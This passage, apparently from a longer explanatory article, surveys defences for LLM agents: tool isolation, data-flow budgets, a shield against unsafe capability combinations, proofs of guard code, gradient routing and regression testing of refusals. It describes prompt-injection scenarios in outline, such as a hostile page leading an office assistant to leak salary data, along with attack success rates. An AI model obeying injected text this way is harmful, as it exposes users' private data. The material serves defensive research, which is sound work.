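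Somebody also has to describe correctly what each tool does and where its data may go. In a separate test, the program blocked every attack and completed every legitimate task when experts wrote the descriptions. It blocked 90.9% of attacks with descriptions written from a checklist, but only 27.3% with naive descriptions, which also halved the number of legitimate tasks completed. These percentages are consistent with a test of only eleven attacks, so they are rough, but the difference is large.

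The strictest-limit rule also can't account for a conclusion that is more sensitive than the facts behind it. If data from all four sources in the expense report example may go to the manager, the rule lets the report mention the job search. If the search history may not go to the manager, the rule blocks the whole report, including the restaurant bill.

### Isolation with controlled channels

Android isolates most apps from one another, so one app can't read another's files or internal state. Apps exchange messages through channels that the operating system controls, so the system can inspect, change or block those messages. Complete isolation would also prevent interactions that people want.

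An AI developer can isolate text from strangers by giving it to a separate copy of the model that has no tools and limiting what that copy can return. If the copy may return only one of k fixed answers, a hostile page can pass on at most log₂ k bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among 1,024 product codes carries ten, which is too little for an instruction to open the salary folder. A 200-word summary could contain such an instruction, so the developer could send the summary straight to the user's screen without letting the model with the tools read it.

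Some tasks need the wider channel because the assistant has to act on outside text, such as installation steps on a web page. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests a related design in which one model plans the task without seeing any outside text, another reads that text without access to tools, and a program tracks where the data may go. The system solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

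Isolating each tool call is not enough by itself. When Jiang and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on GPT-5.1, a simplified version of per-call isolation blocked 10.1% of them. A simplified version of a system that labels each piece of data by secrecy blocked 16.1%, and ChainCaps blocked 59.5%. The researchers built both simplified versions themselves, so the results may not reflect how the complete systems would compare.

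One reason for the difference is that a single scale of secrecy can't express where data may go. A salary table may be fine to send to the payroll office but not to a manager, while a performance review may be fine to send to the manager but not to payroll. With m destinations there are 2ᵐ possible sets of permitted destinations, so a system with ten destinations would need 1,024 labels to distinguish every set, but a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

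The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) cites work by Jing and colleagues showing that the descriptions of tools' capabilities are critical to safety. This agrees with the ChainCaps results, in which poor descriptions did more damage than any difference between models, so boundaries don't help much if the developer draws them in the wrong places.

### Blocking only the dangerous combination

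Strict limits block many harmless actions because they apply whether or not a dangerous combination is complete. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, listed at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a test called CCL-Bench and a more selective defence called an interaction-barrier shield.

CCL-Bench turns existing security tests into matched versions that differ in which capabilities are present. It can then estimate how much of the risk comes from a combination, such as untrusted text (A), private data (B) and a way to send data out (C). The usual measure for three capabilities extends the interaction contrast for pairs:

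I = R(ABC) − R(AB) − R(AC) − R(BC) + R(A) + R(B) + R(C) − R(none).

For the salary leak, every term except R(ABC) is zero, so the contrast equals the leak rate. A tester needs eight versions of the system to measure the contrast, but would detect an interaction that every pairwise test misses.

The shield stores each unsafe combination as a weighted link that can join more than two capabilities. When a tool call would be unsafe, the shield looks for the lowest-penalty change that makes it safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the salary figures from a message has a penalty of 1, asking the user has a penalty of 2, and blocking the message has a penalty of 5. Any of these changes would break up the minimal unsafe set, so the shield would remove the figures and let the rest of the message through.

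Across three sets of security tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 27.03% without a defence to 1.18% with the shield. One set was held back from development, which makes it less likely that the shield merely fits the tests. According to the abstract, the shield also preserves usefulness better than defences that track data flows, at least on tasks that depend on context.

The abstract names no models and gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't say how the shield gets its list of unsafe combinations or how it performs against an attacker who knows how it works. The source of the list matters most for an integrated system, since a shield can block only the combinations on its list. ChainCaps needs no such list, but it blocks more than necessary.

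### Proving the code around the model

Permission checks, filters and data trackers are ordinary programs, so an engineer can specify exactly what they must do, unlike language models, which lack complete specifications. For the office assistant, the engineer could specify that no message leaves without passing the approval step and that no sequence of tool calls increases a budget. The engineer can then try to prove that both properties hold whatever the model outputs.

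Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported on a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs cover security properties, and a computer can check them. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the code before it could prove the property.

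The proof for one library for RISC-V chips shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library does everything its users want. Still, the lower cost of proofs makes it reasonable to ask for them for the small programs that guard an AI agent. ChainCaps, for example, has only about 1,200 lines of Python. Its theorem is about the budget rule, so a further proof would have to show that the code follows the rule.

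Neither proof could show that the developer gave the salary file the right budget. Even a flawless program would release the salaries if someone had marked the folder as public. With proof, the remaining risk therefore lies in the descriptions and in the model's behaviour within its permissions.

### What can a developer do inside shared weights?

These methods all need something to act on, such as a request that a manager can intercept or a piece of data that a budget can attach to. When a coding skill and a maths skill both lower a model's refusal margin, neither sends anything that a program could rank, delay or block. A developer can put filters around the finished model, but these act on the harmful answer and leave the interaction between the skills in place. Removing the part of a task vector that overlaps with refusals changes the weights themselves, but it missed much of the damage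 in the SkillSafe-Bench tests.

#### Training for removable capabilities

Another possibility is to create a boundary during training. In *gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer sets aside some of the weights for a capability that it may want to remove. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights a little after each batch of examples. Gradient routing adds a mask:

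θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x).

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and ∇L(x) for the direction that increases the error on example x. The mask m(x) contains a 1 for each weight that the example may change and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies m(x) and ∇L(x) entry by entry. If x is about dangerous biology, the mask lets it change only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which ideally removes the dangerous knowledge.

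In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version on a model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. When some of the labels were wrong, the method gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than leaving the labelled articles out of training. Relearning the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. This is encouraging because unlearning often only hides knowledge instead of removing it.

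If capabilities were removable parts of a language model, testers could turn them off individually, which they can't do now. Removing a capability would also prevent every unsafe combination that includes it, even combinations nobody had found. A company could, for example, keep advanced virology in a version for approved laboratories and remove it from the public one.

The method still has serious limits. The developer has to choose the capability before training and label enough examples of it. Knowledge of viruses is fairly easy to label, but planning and persuasion are harder because they appear in almost every kind of text. Removal also can't help when users need every capability in the unsafe combination, as they do with reading files and sending messages. And good results on Wikipedia don't show that the method works for the largest models, which learn from far more varied data.

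#### Retesting after every change

For most abilities in shared weights, the developer has to repeat old tests whenever the weights change. Kästner and colleagues describe a practice from ordinary software that makes this more systematic, in which each component comes with tests that should pass whatever else is installed. For example, the WordPress weather plugin could include a test that "[:weather:]" becomes a weather report, and this test would fail as soon as somebody installed the smiley plugin in the wrong order.

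A new skill for a language model could likewise come with a set of requests that the model must handle correctly after every later merge or round of training. The set should include harmful requests to refuse and harmless ones to answer. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes RAMPART, a company tool that does part of this work by turning the findings of red teams (testers who act as attackers) into tests that developers can repeat as a system changes.

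The number of test runs grows faster than the number of skills. If a developer adds twenty skills one at a time, each with 3,000 test runs, and repeats all the earlier tests after each addition, the total is

3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 630,000 runs.

Testing only the new skill each time would take 60,000, but it would miss any damage to the older ones. The developer could run fewer tests by adding several skills between full rounds, but then wouldn't know which skill caused a failure.

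Repeated tests find only the kinds of failure someone has thought to test for. Tests with fixed requests can also miss a shrinking refusal margin. Developers can get earlier warning by repeating adaptive attacks as well and recording how much effort each one needs to succeed.
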